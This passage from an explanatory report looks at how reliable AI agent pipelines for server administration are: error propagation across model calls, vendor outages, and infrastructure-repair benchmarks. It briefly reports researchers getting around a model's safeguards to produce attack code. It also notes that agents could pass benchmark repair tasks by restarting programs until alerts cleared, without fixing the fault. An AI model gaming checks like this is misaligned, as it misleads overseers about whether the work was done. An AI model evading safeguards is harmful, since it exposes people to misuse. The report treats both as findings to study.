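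Another service, Greenlight, limits what agents do. A customer writes instructions in plain language, and the service turns them into rules that can be checked separately from the model, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). The checks use automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to prove or disprove statements about a system, as TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026) explains. AWS says this makes agents trustworthy enough for high-stakes tasks such as moving money, a strong claim for a service still in preview. A proof can show that an action obeys a rule, but not that the rule expresses what the customer meant, and a vague instruction can become a precise rule that misses some cases.

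Infrastructure can also let agents make mistakes safely. MarketBeat reports that AWS is previewing an Aurora database feature that gives an agent an isolated version of a production database, with sensitive data masked. The agent can try a change there first, as the toy shop's pipeline did on its staging copy.

These protections take time to build. Cox Automotive, which provides services to car dealers, paused its wider use of AI to set up identity controls, connections and limits. The company says its engineering team now works 40% faster, but it gives no comparison that would separate the effect of the controls from that of the AI tools. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CloudWeaver needs separate rules for each cloud provider and leave generating them automatically to future work. Someone must also decide between legitimate requests that conflict, since the layer can show an agent that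 another team wants to keep a machine but can't determine which team is right.

### Fewer model calls

A simpler way to avoid a model's mistakes is to use a model only where the task needs one. A script for the toy shop's backup, for example, is written to copy the same folders every time, so engineers can test it once and rely on it until something around it changes. Erickson's fixed queries at NVIDIA and Alier Forment's two simplest scaffoldings support this view, though they all still used a model.

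Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, combines a model with fixed procedures in its disaster recovery system. HKU SPACE's *How Intuit built an agentic disaster recovery assistant with Amazon Bedrock* describes an engineer who asks the agent to fail over a payment service (move it to a backup system). The agent identifies the service, finds its existing recovery workflows and selects one, or asks the engineer to choose if several apply. It then checks whether the service is ready and whether company rules allow a change at that time. It starts the workflow only after these checks, and reports each stage as it runs.

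The agent picks a service and a recovery workflow instead of writing recovery commands during an emergency. It could still pick the wrong service or workflow, but it has far fewer ways to make a mistake, and an engineer can quickly check its choice. Since an engineer also starts the process, the design would satisfy most people who want a person to decide.

Microsoft argues that scripts are not enough because they are rigid and do the same thing whatever the circumstances. Its agent might respond to the same symptom with a restart one day and with more capacity another. This is an advantage when nobody has worked out in advance how to tell the two situations apart. Once somebody has, a program can make that test without a model. So the disagreement is partly about how much of the work consists of familiar problems. A hosting company that gets the same request from thousands of shops has more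 reason to write a fixed procedure than a company with one unusual system, but either would have to keep its procedures up to date.

A related dispute is whether one agent should do the remaining work or several should share it. A single agent keeps everything it has read in one history. If it found the toy shop's nightly stock import during the inspection, that information would still be in that history when it switched the PHP version, at least until compaction. With separate agents, the one that makes the switch has that information only if the orchestrator passes it on. Agents can also pass on errors when they hand over work, as they did in LLo11yPop.

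AWS, by contrast, divides incident response into triage, investigation, mitigation and learning, which it says is how the best reliability teams work. The stages share a map of the application and a journal of the investigation, so less information should be lost between them. AWS says it has since added specialists in subjects such as networking and costs, and a fast agent that gives a preliminary cause while the main investigation continues.

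There is also a technical reason to use more than one agent. AWS lets a custom agent nearing the limit of its context window pass its work to a second agent with the same tools, instead of relying on compaction in a long job. The handover can lose details, as compaction can.

The kind of work probably matters more than the number of agents. Several agents can search different logs at the same time without interfering with each other, and if one finds nothing useful, the customer loses a little money. Agents that change the same server can undo each other's work. Cloudflare's seven reviewers all read code and report to one coordinator, so their success is weak evidence on whether seven agents should edit code.

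### Where the views part

The case for letting agents act alone depends on their choosing the wrong action on live systems no more often than the engineers or scripts they would replace, at least on the tasks they handle unattended. It also depends on the limits placed on agents being able to contain the remaining mistakes, and on waiting for approval being harmful. If most faults could safely wait until morning, an agent that can act overnight would be much less useful.

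Supporters of human approval can accept a less reliable agent, but they need reviewers to recognise its mistakes. Reviewers have to be able to spot a bad command at night, in a long series of good ones, with only the information that the agent provides. If they approve nearly everything, the approval step causes delay and records who approved each command, but adds little safety.

Relying on the infrastructure works only if most harmful actions can be recognised before they run or reversed afterwards. A program can detect that two agents are trying to change the same machine. A mistake that breaks no rule, such as publishing the wrong opening hours, is harder to detect. Reversal also has to restore everything that matters, including orders and messages that arrived after the change. People who favour letting the system act alone depend on much of this too, because the limits they would set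 are mostly rules of the same kind.

The case for fewer model calls holds only if much of the work is familiar enough for someone to write a procedure in advance, and if extra calls add more errors than they remove. If a second model reliably catches the first one's mistakes, a longer chain could be safer than a short one, and AWS's division of labour would look better than a single agent.

Who pays for damage also affects how much a system is left to do alone. An operator that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to add approval gates and limits, even if they slow the work down. If the customer bears the loss, the operator has less reason to give up the speed and low cost that make these systems attractive to sell.

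## Whether errors grow or get corrected along a chain of model calls

A longer chain of model calls can make a pipeline more or less reliable, depending on how often each step introduces an error, how often a later step detects it, and whether that later step has the information to correct it.

### The basic formula

Suppose a pipeline has *n* steps, each step produces the right output with probability *p*, and an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The probabilities multiply, so the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. If each of the toy shop's twelve calls is right 98% of the time, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.98¹², or 78.5%, and more than one job in five goes wrong.

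Longer jobs are much more likely to fail. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that if each step is 99% accurate, a ten-step job has a 90.4% chance of success and a hundred-step job has only a 36.6% chance. They work for Lyzr, a company with a commercial interest in agent reliability, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

By the same formula, a chain with 98% success per step drops to 80% success after about 11 steps and to 50% after about 34. The ratio of these lengths is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, whatever the value of *p*. The same ratio holds for time if the risk of a fatal error stays constant from minute to minute (a constant hazard). An operator can test this on its own records by comparing the job length at which 80% of jobs succeed with the length at which half do. A ratio well above 0.32 would suggest that the risk rises during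 a job, perhaps because the context window fills up. A ratio well below it would suggest that the risk is highest at the start, or that the records mix easy jobs with hard ones.

A check after every step would cut the failures from 22% of jobs to 5%, assuming it catches 80% of errors, never rejects a right output and allows one retry, which is right 98% of the time, like the first attempt. A step then succeeds if the first attempt is right (0.98), or if it is wrong, the check catches it and the retry is right (0.02 × 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.0157). The success rate is therefore 99.57% per step and about 95% for the chain. Nearly all the remaining errors are silent, because of the 0.43% of outputs that are still wrong, 0.40% got past the check on the first attempt.

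### What breaks the formula

The formula's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. If call 1 misreads the toy shop's request, the other eleven calls can make no mistakes of their own and still complete the wrong job. Errors with a shared cause cluster in the same jobs, which raises a chain's success rate but makes second opinions less reliable. If all twelve steps fail together in the same 2% of jobs, 98% of jobs still succeed, compared with 78.5% under the formula.

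Majority voting doesn't correct errors that most of the models share. Patel's group proposes running each step on several models and taking the most common answer. If five models are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, at least three are wrong in only about 0.12% of cases. But if their errors all come from misreading the same ambiguous sentences in the same way, the vote is wrong 5% of the time, and the operator pays for five calls that are no more accurate than one. Patel's group assumes the errors are independent because the models use different random seeds and sampling settings, but a different seed doesn't make an ambiguous sentence clearer.

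A checker with the same blind spot as the model it checks causes similar trouble. Suppose half of all errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, and it misses all of these but catches 80% of the others. It then catches 40% overall, and the twelve-step chain succeeds 86% of the time instead of 95%. An operator who had measured the checker on random slips would expect 95%.

Other errors are repaired by later steps, so the basic formula underestimates the chance of success. Let *h* be the probability that a step spoils work that was right, and *r* the probability that it repairs work that was wrong. If the work is right with probability *c* before a step, it is right afterwards with probability *c*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *c*)*r*. When *r* is zero, this gives the basic formula with *p* = 1 − *h*. When *r* is above zero, the chance of success in a long chain levels off at *r*/(*r* +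 *h*) instead of falling towards zero. With *h* at 2% and *r* at 10%, a chain of twelve steps succeeds 87% of the time and a chain of a hundred steps 83% of the time. The basic formula gives 13% for a hundred steps.

So a modest ability to repair errors matters a lot in a long chain. The experiments below suggest that *r* is high for some kinds of error and almost zero for others.

### What a handover loses

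A step can fail without making a mistake of its own if the previous step left something out. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect by splitting mathematics problems among several model calls. In its main four-call pipeline, the first call lists the numbers and the question, the second writes down the arithmetic needed, and the last states the answer in a fixed format.

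The researchers ran each pipeline in two versions on the same 200 problems. In one, every call after the first received only the previous call's output. In the other, it also received the original problem. The model, instructions and output length limit stayed the same, so the difference in accuracy came from information lost between calls. The researchers call this difference the decomposition tax.

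Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, lost the most accuracy when the work was divided into a chain of calls. On the MATH-500 problem set, it solved 79.5% of problems in a single call and 15.0% in a pipeline where each call saw only the previous output. When each call also saw the problem, it solved 55.5%, recovering about 63% of the loss. The median recovery was also about 63% across 322 comparisons in which a single call clearly beat the pipeline.

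Most of the 21 open models in the study lost some accuracy when they worked in a pipeline instead of a single call. In the main pipeline, the loss was statistically distinguishable from zero for 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and for 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard, a set of difficult word problems. Newer models also lost accuracy. Gemma 4 12B solved 86.5% of the MATH-500 problems in one call, 45.0% in the pipeline and 82.0% in the pipeline with the problem restored.

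To test whether the models did better simply because the prompt was longer, the researchers replaced nearly all the words of the GSM-Hard problems with blanks and kept the layout. Accuracy didn't improve for any of the three models they tried. Even including half of the real problem barely helped, which makes sense if a problem can't be solved without the other half.

In a three-call pipeline, Gemma 3 12B lost 36.5 points when one call had to list the numerical quantities and the question. A list of the numbers 40, 12 and 3 doesn't show whether the 12 are part of the 40. Telling the call to keep "every relationship stated between" the quantities as well cut the loss to 7.0 points, and also asking for prose instead of a list cut it to 4.5. The instruction to keep relationships helped all nine models tested on MATH-500.

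An operator may not want to include the original request in every call, so it matters which call gets it. Bu's team built a pipeline that loses information between its second and third calls. For Gemma 3 12B, showing the problem only to the third call recovered 23.5 points of accuracy, compared with 25.0 when every call saw it. Showing it only to the second call lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. On both problem sets, all seven models did better when they saw the problem after the loss than before it. On MATH-500, showing it before the loss was worse for all seven than showing it to neither call. The second call could read the whole problem but still had to compress it into the same short list, which explains why the extra text didn't help, though it is less clear why it lowered accuracy.

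The team also proposed a rule for predicting, from the wording of the instructions, which call would lose most, but the rule failed a test they had fixed in advance. To find the weak handover in its own pipeline, an operator therefore has to show the original request to one call at a time and measure what changes.

These models have 1 to 24 billion parameters and are much weaker than those commercial pipelines typically use for difficult steps. The tasks also have little in common with server work. The tax was smaller in all four comparisons on the only other kind of task the researchers could measure cleanly, though these involved only two models. A server pipeline can also look up missing details. If the inspection in the toy shop's job left out the PHP version, a later call could get it from the server. The server has no record of what the customer wanted, so that information needs more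 protection.

Even with the problem restored to every call, the main pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons, and it trailed by 12 points on average. This supports the case for fewer model calls, at least for work that fits into one. The toy shop's upgrade doesn't fit into one call, because the repair depends on an error that appears only after the staging test.

### Which errors later steps repair

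A visible fault is much easier to repair than a silent one. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of fault in a chain of sums in which each stage uses the previous stage's result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out every stage, with 30 runs for each kind of fault.

When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and got the right final answer every time. When an instruction didn't make clear which operation to perform, the model guessed correctly in 30% of runs. The final answer was wrong in all 90 runs with the other three faults: wrong information in the context, contradictory results from earlier steps, and action taken before the necessary facts had arrived. Nothing had crashed in these runs, so the model had no error message to react to.

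Retries delayed the discovery of these silent errors but didn't fix them, because the second attempt started from the same bad input and repeated the mistake. The check-and-retry calculation above assumed that a second attempt is right 98% of the time, which is reasonable for random errors. If the input is wrong, that chance may be close to zero, and an operator who relies on retries will overestimate the chain's reliability.

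The researchers then presented the same sums as a loan application that passes through four business roles. Recovery from tool faults fell to 70%, recovery from unclear instructions rose to 40%, and every run with one of the three silent errors still failed. On the plain sums, two other Claude models showed nearly the same pattern, except that Opus 4.8 recovered in three of the 30 runs (10%) with contradictory results.

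An error planted in the first stage also spread further in longer chains. Excluding tool faults, it corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.67 in a seven-stage chain. Chen and colleagues warn that this is partly a result of the design, since each stage needs the previous stage's number and a wrong one has to spread. The stages of a server job depend less on each other. For example, wrong opening hours on the toy shop's home page don't affect the PHP upgrade. They also point out that one model played every role and that the workflows were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often commercial pipelines fail. The contrast between visible and silent faults seems more likely to apply to those pipelines.

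The orchestrator can introduce an error by sending a task to the wrong place. The same study tested this on 26 short task descriptions. A rule based only on keywords and labels routed all 16 ordinary cases correctly but failed on all ten cases with missing or misleading labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the descriptions, got all 26 right. A simpler method, which compared the words of each description with sample texts and used no language model, got all ten difficult cases and 88% of the ordinary ones right. The benefit came from reading the description, so an operator might not need a model for routing. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and the test is too small and too easy to separate good methods from very good ones.

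Later steps do better when they can see the original question. In Barrak's *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), three models answer the same multiple-choice question in turn, and each sees the question and any earlier answers. The roles are called planner, executor and critic, but the planner only proposes an answer. GPT-4o was wrong on 40.5% of one set of exam questions when it went first, but when Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it, 90.9% of the final answers were right. In every combination of model and role, the later steps corrected more answers than they made wrong.

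Gemini scored 92.4% when it answered the same questions alone, which makes the result less impressive. Much of the correction came from putting better models later in the chain, and an operator could have skipped the earlier models.

Barrak also writes that the "vast majority" of unrepaired failures began with the planner, but gives no percentage. The method of assigning blame makes this outcome likely. If all three models get a question wrong, the planner gets the blame because it was wrong first, so a question that none of them could answer counts as a planning failure. Checking a plan carefully makes sense because every later step depends on it, but this study doesn't show how many failures in real server work start with the plan.

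*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that errors can shrink along a chain. Models wrote in turn about subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and each received the original prompt and all the earlier texts. A score for unsupported claims (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.422 for the first text to 0.272 for the third.

The order of the models may explain much of the fall. To six decimal places, GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for all the first texts, and Llama 3 70B's equals the average for all the third texts. Apparently GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went last in the three-model chains. Llama may simply make fewer unsupported claims, or the scoring may favour its style. Jamshidi and colleagues would have to compare different orders to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position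 in the chain. Factual accuracy also slipped, from 0.789 to 0.769. In 15.2% of the tracked transitions, the later model dropped a claim or made a correct one wrong. Some of the apparent correction was therefore deletion, which can be harmless in an essay but not in a configuration file.

### Where a check does most good

A check works best before later steps have turned the wrong fact into something else. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a test on a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. One extracts figures from a company's filings, another calculates changes and ratios, a third turns the results into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 of the extracted figures, mostly by 15 to 40%, and let the chain continue. They then measured how many of the errors two kinds of checker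 found at each stage.

| Text checked | GPT-4o, without the filings | Program with the correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Prose report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In one example, a company's cost of sales was changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. Anyone with the filing can compare the two figures. Once the report gives only an 8.3% rise in costs, a checker has to work out which figures produced that percentage. A better model helps at the extraction stage, where Qwen3.5 found 87.0% of the errors. But it can't use general knowledge to spot a wrong amount that would be plausible for a large company.

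The table probably overstates how hard the errors are to detect. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, about a third of the altered figures were gone from the text by the time the writer finished. A checker can't find a missing figure, although a ratio that an agent calculated from it may remain in the text.

That experiment also compared where the check was placed. With no check, 60.7% of the altered figures reached the final report. With one at the end, 58.4% did, and with one after every handover, only 16.2% did. The check at the end could only report an error, because no agent came after it to correct it, whereas a real operator could send the report back. The comparison shows that a check needs some way to act on what it finds, but it provides less evidence about how well a late check with that ability would work.

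The three checks between agents also tended to miss the same errors. Individually, they found 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. If they had failed independently, they would have found 89% together, but they found only 76.9%, hardly more than the first check alone. All three used the same program, so when it couldn't match a figure at the first handover, the later checks usually missed the error too. An operator would probably gain more from a different kind of check than from a third copy of the same one.

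A checker's information matters at least as much as its position in the chain. Chen's team gave a model permission to correct suspicious values in their chain of sums. The model recovered from 67% of the unclear or silent faults when it was also given the correct result of the previous stage, but from 8% without that result, about the same as with no permission to correct. Telling a model to look for mistakes achieves little if it has nothing reliable to compare the work with. The program in Singh and Pawar's study had the correct figures, which partly explains its success.

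A pipeline can also find a problem and still fail to repair it. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) damaged the evidence in 60 consumer complaint cases by compressing it, removing parts or adding contradictions. The model GLM-5.2 then made a decision, audited it and handled the escalation. Among outputs with a valid format, the audit step detected the damage every time, but the escalation step never recovered a successful result. Valid formats became somewhat more common as the evidence got worse, so a format check would have been misleading. The study used a single run with one model, and much of the scoring depended on the model's own answers. Singh and Pawar saw a milder version of the problem. In 87 of the 266 cases in which a check caught a wrong figure, the next agent removed the figure without supplying the right one.

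### One wrong time in the toy shop's job

Suppose the toy shop's message arrives at nine in the morning, and call 1 records the six o'clock rule as "not before 06:00" instead of "not before 18:00". The record has a valid format and 06:00 is a valid time, so the program saves it.

Call 2 gets the record without the original message and makes a sensible plan around the wrong hour. Calls 3 to 8 don't use the time. The backup and plugin repair work and the staging tests pass, so an engineer reading the log would think the job was going well. At call 9, the program checks that 06:00 has passed and changes the live site in the middle of the shopping day.

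No model in Chen's tests reliably repaired this kind of silent error. Retrying call 9, or running it on another vendor's model, would use the same record. Making calls 2 to 8 perfect would not make the chain any safer. The opening hours on the home page are better protected, because the program in call 10 compares them with the customer's own message.

Call 12 also receives that message, so it might detect the mistake if its readings include the time of the change. By then the live site has already changed. If the upgrade interrupted the checkout for a few minutes, a rollback would restore the old PHP version but not the lost orders.

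The best place for a check is straight after call 1, where a program or a second model can compare each item in the record with the message. The message is a few sentences long, so the comparison takes little computation. The orchestrator could also send the customer's sentence about closing time to call 9 along with the record, much as Bu's team restored the problem after the point of loss. Bu's team tested this on mathematics, so an operator would need to try it on real requests.

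Here the message makes clear whether "six" means morning or evening, because the shop says "tonight" and gives its closing time. If the shop had written only "not before six", a second model could easily make the same wrong guess as the first, and the only reliable check would be to ask the shop.

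## What happens when a model vendor's API fails or changes

A pipeline can fail even if its models make no mistakes, because the operator depends on other companies to run them. A vendor's API may be down when a job starts, or stop responding halfway through. The vendor may also withdraw the model, or change it after the operator has tested it.

### How often the models are available

Suppose a pipeline needs models from three vendors, and each vendor's API works 99.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, all three work at once about 98.5% of the time (0.995³). Over 90 days, at least one API would be down for about 32 hours in total, compared with about 11 hours if the pipeline used only one vendor.

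A pipeline's exposure to outages depends more on how many vendors it uses than on how many calls it makes. If the toy shop's pipeline makes twelve calls to one vendor within a few minutes, the calls will usually all succeed or all fail, because most outages last much longer than a few minutes.

The 99.5% uptime figure is realistic for one large vendor. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% uptime for the Claude API over the 90 days to 10 June 2026, or about 18 hours of downtime. By 26 August, its reported uptime was 99.46%, or about 12 hours of downtime. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% uptime for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026. In early September the figure was 99.94%, or a little over an hour of downtime in 90 days, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

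These figures are averages over all customers and models, so one customer's experience can be much worse. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (2025), Chu, Talluri and colleagues explain that OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage, which affects a fairly small share of users, as 0.3 minutes. They applied the same weighting to Anthropic's records from July 2023 to August 2024. All 25 outages of the Claude API were partial, so the weighting reduced the total from 1,675 minutes to 502. A customer affected by every outage would have lost the full 1,675 minutes.

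Vendors also write these records themselves. Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints, provides an outside count. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that days with a surge of complaints about AI and cloud services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later. People probably complain more about a service once they depend on it for work, so the increase doesn't show that the services were down eight times as long.

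Chu's group found that incidents were most common between 8:00 and 16:00 California time, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more of them on weekdays. If the toy shop is in Britain, its upgrade would start after closing, at 18:00, which is normally 10:00 in California and within those hours. These records end in August 2024, so an operator should check newer ones before moving its jobs to another time.

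### When a second vendor helps

A spare vendor can make a step much more dependable. If two vendors are each up 99.5% of the time and their outages are independent, at least one is up 1 − 0.005² of the time, or 99.9975%. That leaves about three minutes of downtime in 90 days. But if half of the first vendor's outages also affect the spare, availability falls to 99.75%, which means more than five hours of downtime over the same period.

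Models from the same vendor often fail together. On 24 August 2026, errors affected Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and other Claude models for nearly three hours, so switching a pipeline from Fable to Opus would have done little to avoid them.

Different vendors fail at the same time much less often. The OpenAI and Anthropic APIs had outages on the same day only once in the 14 months for which Chu and colleagues had records of both. Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had no outages on the same day, even though both used Google's cloud.

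On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had problems within a few hours. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents overlapped for 78 minutes. Nobody has established a common cause, and Notebookcheck points out that outsiders can hardly tell which vendors share infrastructure. OpenAI's incident covered ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, so pipelines that called OpenAI's API may have been unaffected.

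The spare model also has to handle the same prompt. If it does so correctly only 80% of the time, one answer in five will be wrong while the first vendor is down. An outage is visible, but the pipeline may not detect these errors, and later steps rarely repair them. For a step that changes a live site, pausing the job may be safer than using a model that the operator has hardly tested.

### When a job stops halfway

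A program can wait out a short outage. On 10 November 2026, two of Anthropic's models returned overload errors for four minutes. A program that waits ten seconds after its first failure and doubles the wait each time would have succeeded by its sixth attempt, about five minutes after the first. But the median incident in Chu's records took 0.77 hours to resolve for Anthropic's API and 1.23 hours for OpenAI's, so the orchestrator also needs a way to pause a job and resume it later.

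Repeating a failed model call is usually safe, because the call only produces text. The operator may pay twice and get slightly different wording. Repeating an action is riskier, as with the repeated refund described earlier. Suppose the toy shop's pipeline sends a mailing service a request to email a newsletter and gets no reply within 30 seconds (a timeout). The request may never have arrived, the service may still be working on it, or the newsletter may have gone out and only the reply was lost. If the pipeline retries without checking, every customer may get the newsletter twice.

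An idempotency key prevents this if the receiving service supports it. An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once, like setting PHP to 8.4. Sending a newsletter isn't naturally idempotent, but a key can make it so:

1. The orchestrator saves the text, the list of recipients and a unique key, such as `toyshop-481-newsletter`.
2. It sends all three to the mailing service, which stores the key and later adds the result.
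3. If the reply doesn't arrive, the orchestrator sends the same request with the same key.
4. The service finds the key in its records and returns the stored result, or reports that the work is still in progress. It doesn't send the newsletter again.

This protection can fail when a language model writes the text. If the orchestrator repeats the whole step after the timeout, the model may write a slightly different newsletter. A program that calculates the key from the text would then produce a new key, and the service would send both versions. The orchestrator should save the model's text before it acts, and base the key on the job and the step. Services may also delete old keys, so a retry after a long outage can still send a duplicate.

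After a crash, the orchestrator can use its saved log to resume at the first unfinished step. If that step may already have run, the orchestrator has to check, for example by reading the current PHP version from the server or asking the mailing service whether the newsletter went out. If the service offers neither idempotency keys nor a way to check, somebody has to decide whether to risk doing the action twice or risk not doing it at all.

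A pipeline that places orders needs to log every action, because one missing entry can make it place the same order twice. Chu and colleagues suggest that occasional checkpoints, or saved copies of a job's progress, are enough because failures are usually days apart, which is sensible for a job that only produces text.

The order of the steps also affects the state of the site after an interruption. In call 9, the toy shop's pipeline copies the repaired plugin to the live site and then changes the PHP version. If the job stops between the two steps, the site runs the repaired plugin on the old PHP version, which probably works. In the reverse order, the site would run the broken plugin on the new PHP version and could stay down until the job resumed.

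Delays can cause similar trouble, as two incidents in November 2026 show. During a fault in its payment system, Anthropic told customers whose plans hadn't updated that they didn't need to pay again, and applied the delayed payments later. A program that treated the delay as a failure might have paid twice. The day before, some scheduled tasks on Anthropic's platform ran more than two hours late, and others didn't run at all. A skipped task may produce no error message, so an operator that schedules nightly backups this way needs a separate program to check that each backup exists.

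### When a vendor withdraws a model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. The US government responded by ordering Anthropic to block all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and a more capable model, Mythos 5, worldwide.

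The government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls* reports that Anthropic restored access on its own platform first and promised to restore it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as soon as it could. Buying the same model through a second company would therefore not have protected an operator from the outage.

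The suspension lasted about 19 days, roughly forty times the downtime implied by Anthropic's uptime figure for the 90 days to 26 August. That figure evidently excludes the suspension, which fell entirely within those 90 days. An operator that judged the risk by published uptime alone would have missed by far the longest interruption. But the suspension covered only two models, so operators could keep working by switching to an older Claude model, which often doesn't help in an ordinary outage.

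A commercial dispute can also threaten access. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several vendors, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken their contracts. Its contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, but withheld future models in the meantime.

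Cursor could probably have coped with losing access to OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said they served about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts.

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access to its models. It extended the deadline in November and announced a new agreement on 2 December, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. Cursor is now called Grok Build and offers the whole GPT-6 family. The agreement also adds protections governing how SpaceX can use the models' outputs.

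AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. A hosting company that expects to be sold should check its model contracts for a change-of-ownership clause.

A pipeline that runs unattended needs a replacement model that its operator has already tested, because no programmer is there to pick another from a menu when the current one disappears. Running a model on the operator's own hardware, as ManageLM recommends for writing commands, avoids the risk that a vendor will have an outage or withdraw the model. But such a model is usually weaker than the large ones vendors host, and the operator has to keep the hardware running.

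### When the model behind a name changes

Anthropic restored Fable 5 under the same name but changed how some requests are handled. It added a classifier, a second model that looks for prompts linked to the safeguard problem. The system blocks those prompts and sends them to the older Opus 4.8. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said the new classifiers would block more cybersecurity tasks.

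A server pipeline might ask a model to explain a suspicious log entry or repair a plugin with a security flaw. If the classifier mistakes such a request for an attack, an older model answers it. Anthropic says the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the reported technique, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmless requests the classifier also diverts.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on infrastructure repairs, using a fixed version of each model and of the program around it. It excluded vendors' model routers, which choose a model for each request, because the choice can change without notice and make the results impossible to reproduce. Scores varied by more than 25 points between models run in the same surrounding program. If an operator uses a router, its tests likewise apply only to the models that the router chose at the time.

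Retirement is easier to notice, because requests for a retired model fail. The operator still has to test a replacement in time, and new versions appear quickly. Fable 5 appears in Anthropic's incident records in August 2026, and Fable 5.1 and 5.2 appear by November. Older models can remain in service for a while. Opus 4.6 was still on Anthropic's list of models affected by an incident on 3 September.

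An operator can look for silent changes by sending the same test requests at regular intervals, but a small decline is hard to detect. If a model's success rate on each step of a twelve-step chain falls from 98% to 95%, the chain's success rate falls from 78.5% to 54%. With 100 test requests for one step and an alarm at five or more failures, the operator would catch the decline only about 56% of the time, and an unchanged model would set off a false alarm in about 5% of test rounds. With 300 requests and an alarm at eleven or more failures, the operator would catch the decline nearly nine times in ten, with slightly fewer false alarms.

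## How often agents complete server administration tasks

An agent may not finish a task even when a vendor's models are available. Researchers measure how often agents succeed by deliberately breaking a running system and having an agent repair it.

### How a live test works

The researchers set up a real system, such as a group of servers that run an online shop, and send it artificial traffic. They introduce a fault, for example by changing a port number so that two programs can no longer connect. The agent gets the tools an administrator would use and either a description of the problem or only a stream of alerts. When the agent stops or runs out of time, a program it can't see checks the state of the system.

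A test must give the agent a fault it can repair. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests that only create symptoms, such as dropped network traffic, because the agent can end the symptoms only by switching off the tool that causes them. It also points out that in ITBench, an older test, an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair tasks by restarting programs until the alert cleared, without fixing the defect.

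Scores from different tests can mean different things. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) gives an agent 0.20 for noticing a fault, 0.30 for naming its cause, 0.30 for fixing it and 0.20 for causing no new damage. An agent that diagnosed every fault correctly but repaired none could therefore score 0.70.

### Repairs that leave work unfinished

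InfraBench has twelve infrastructure repair tasks, including switching a machine back on through its remote power control, removing a crashed server from a shared database, and installing a storage system. Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and the program around it, with three attempts per task. Each attempt started on a freshly built system. The agent had full administrator rights, typically 30 minutes, and no human help. If it cut off its own access to a server, it didn't get another try.

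Average scores ranged from 45.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 89.2% for Claude Fable 5. These scores include partial credit and give more weight to checks that few agents passed. Fable 5 also had the highest share of attempts that passed every check, at 28 of 36, or 77.8%. The scores are much higher than those in Tarasova's older, single-attempt test of infrastructure code. InfraBench included no OpenAI models, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so today's best agents may do better.

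The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, but 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last. For example, an agent might correct a server's network settings in memory but not in the saved configuration, so the fault would return at the next restart. The agents passed only 38.9% of the checks on cleanup, but just two of the twelve tasks had such checks, so this is weak evidence about cleanup in general.

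One of those two tasks recreates an incident at a university computing centre that uses Pelican, a program for sharing scientific data. Staff had rebuilt a server that supplied data, and its new identity did not match the one in the shared registry. This mismatch blocked users' requests. The agent had to correct the registry, restore the services that depended on it and close the incident.

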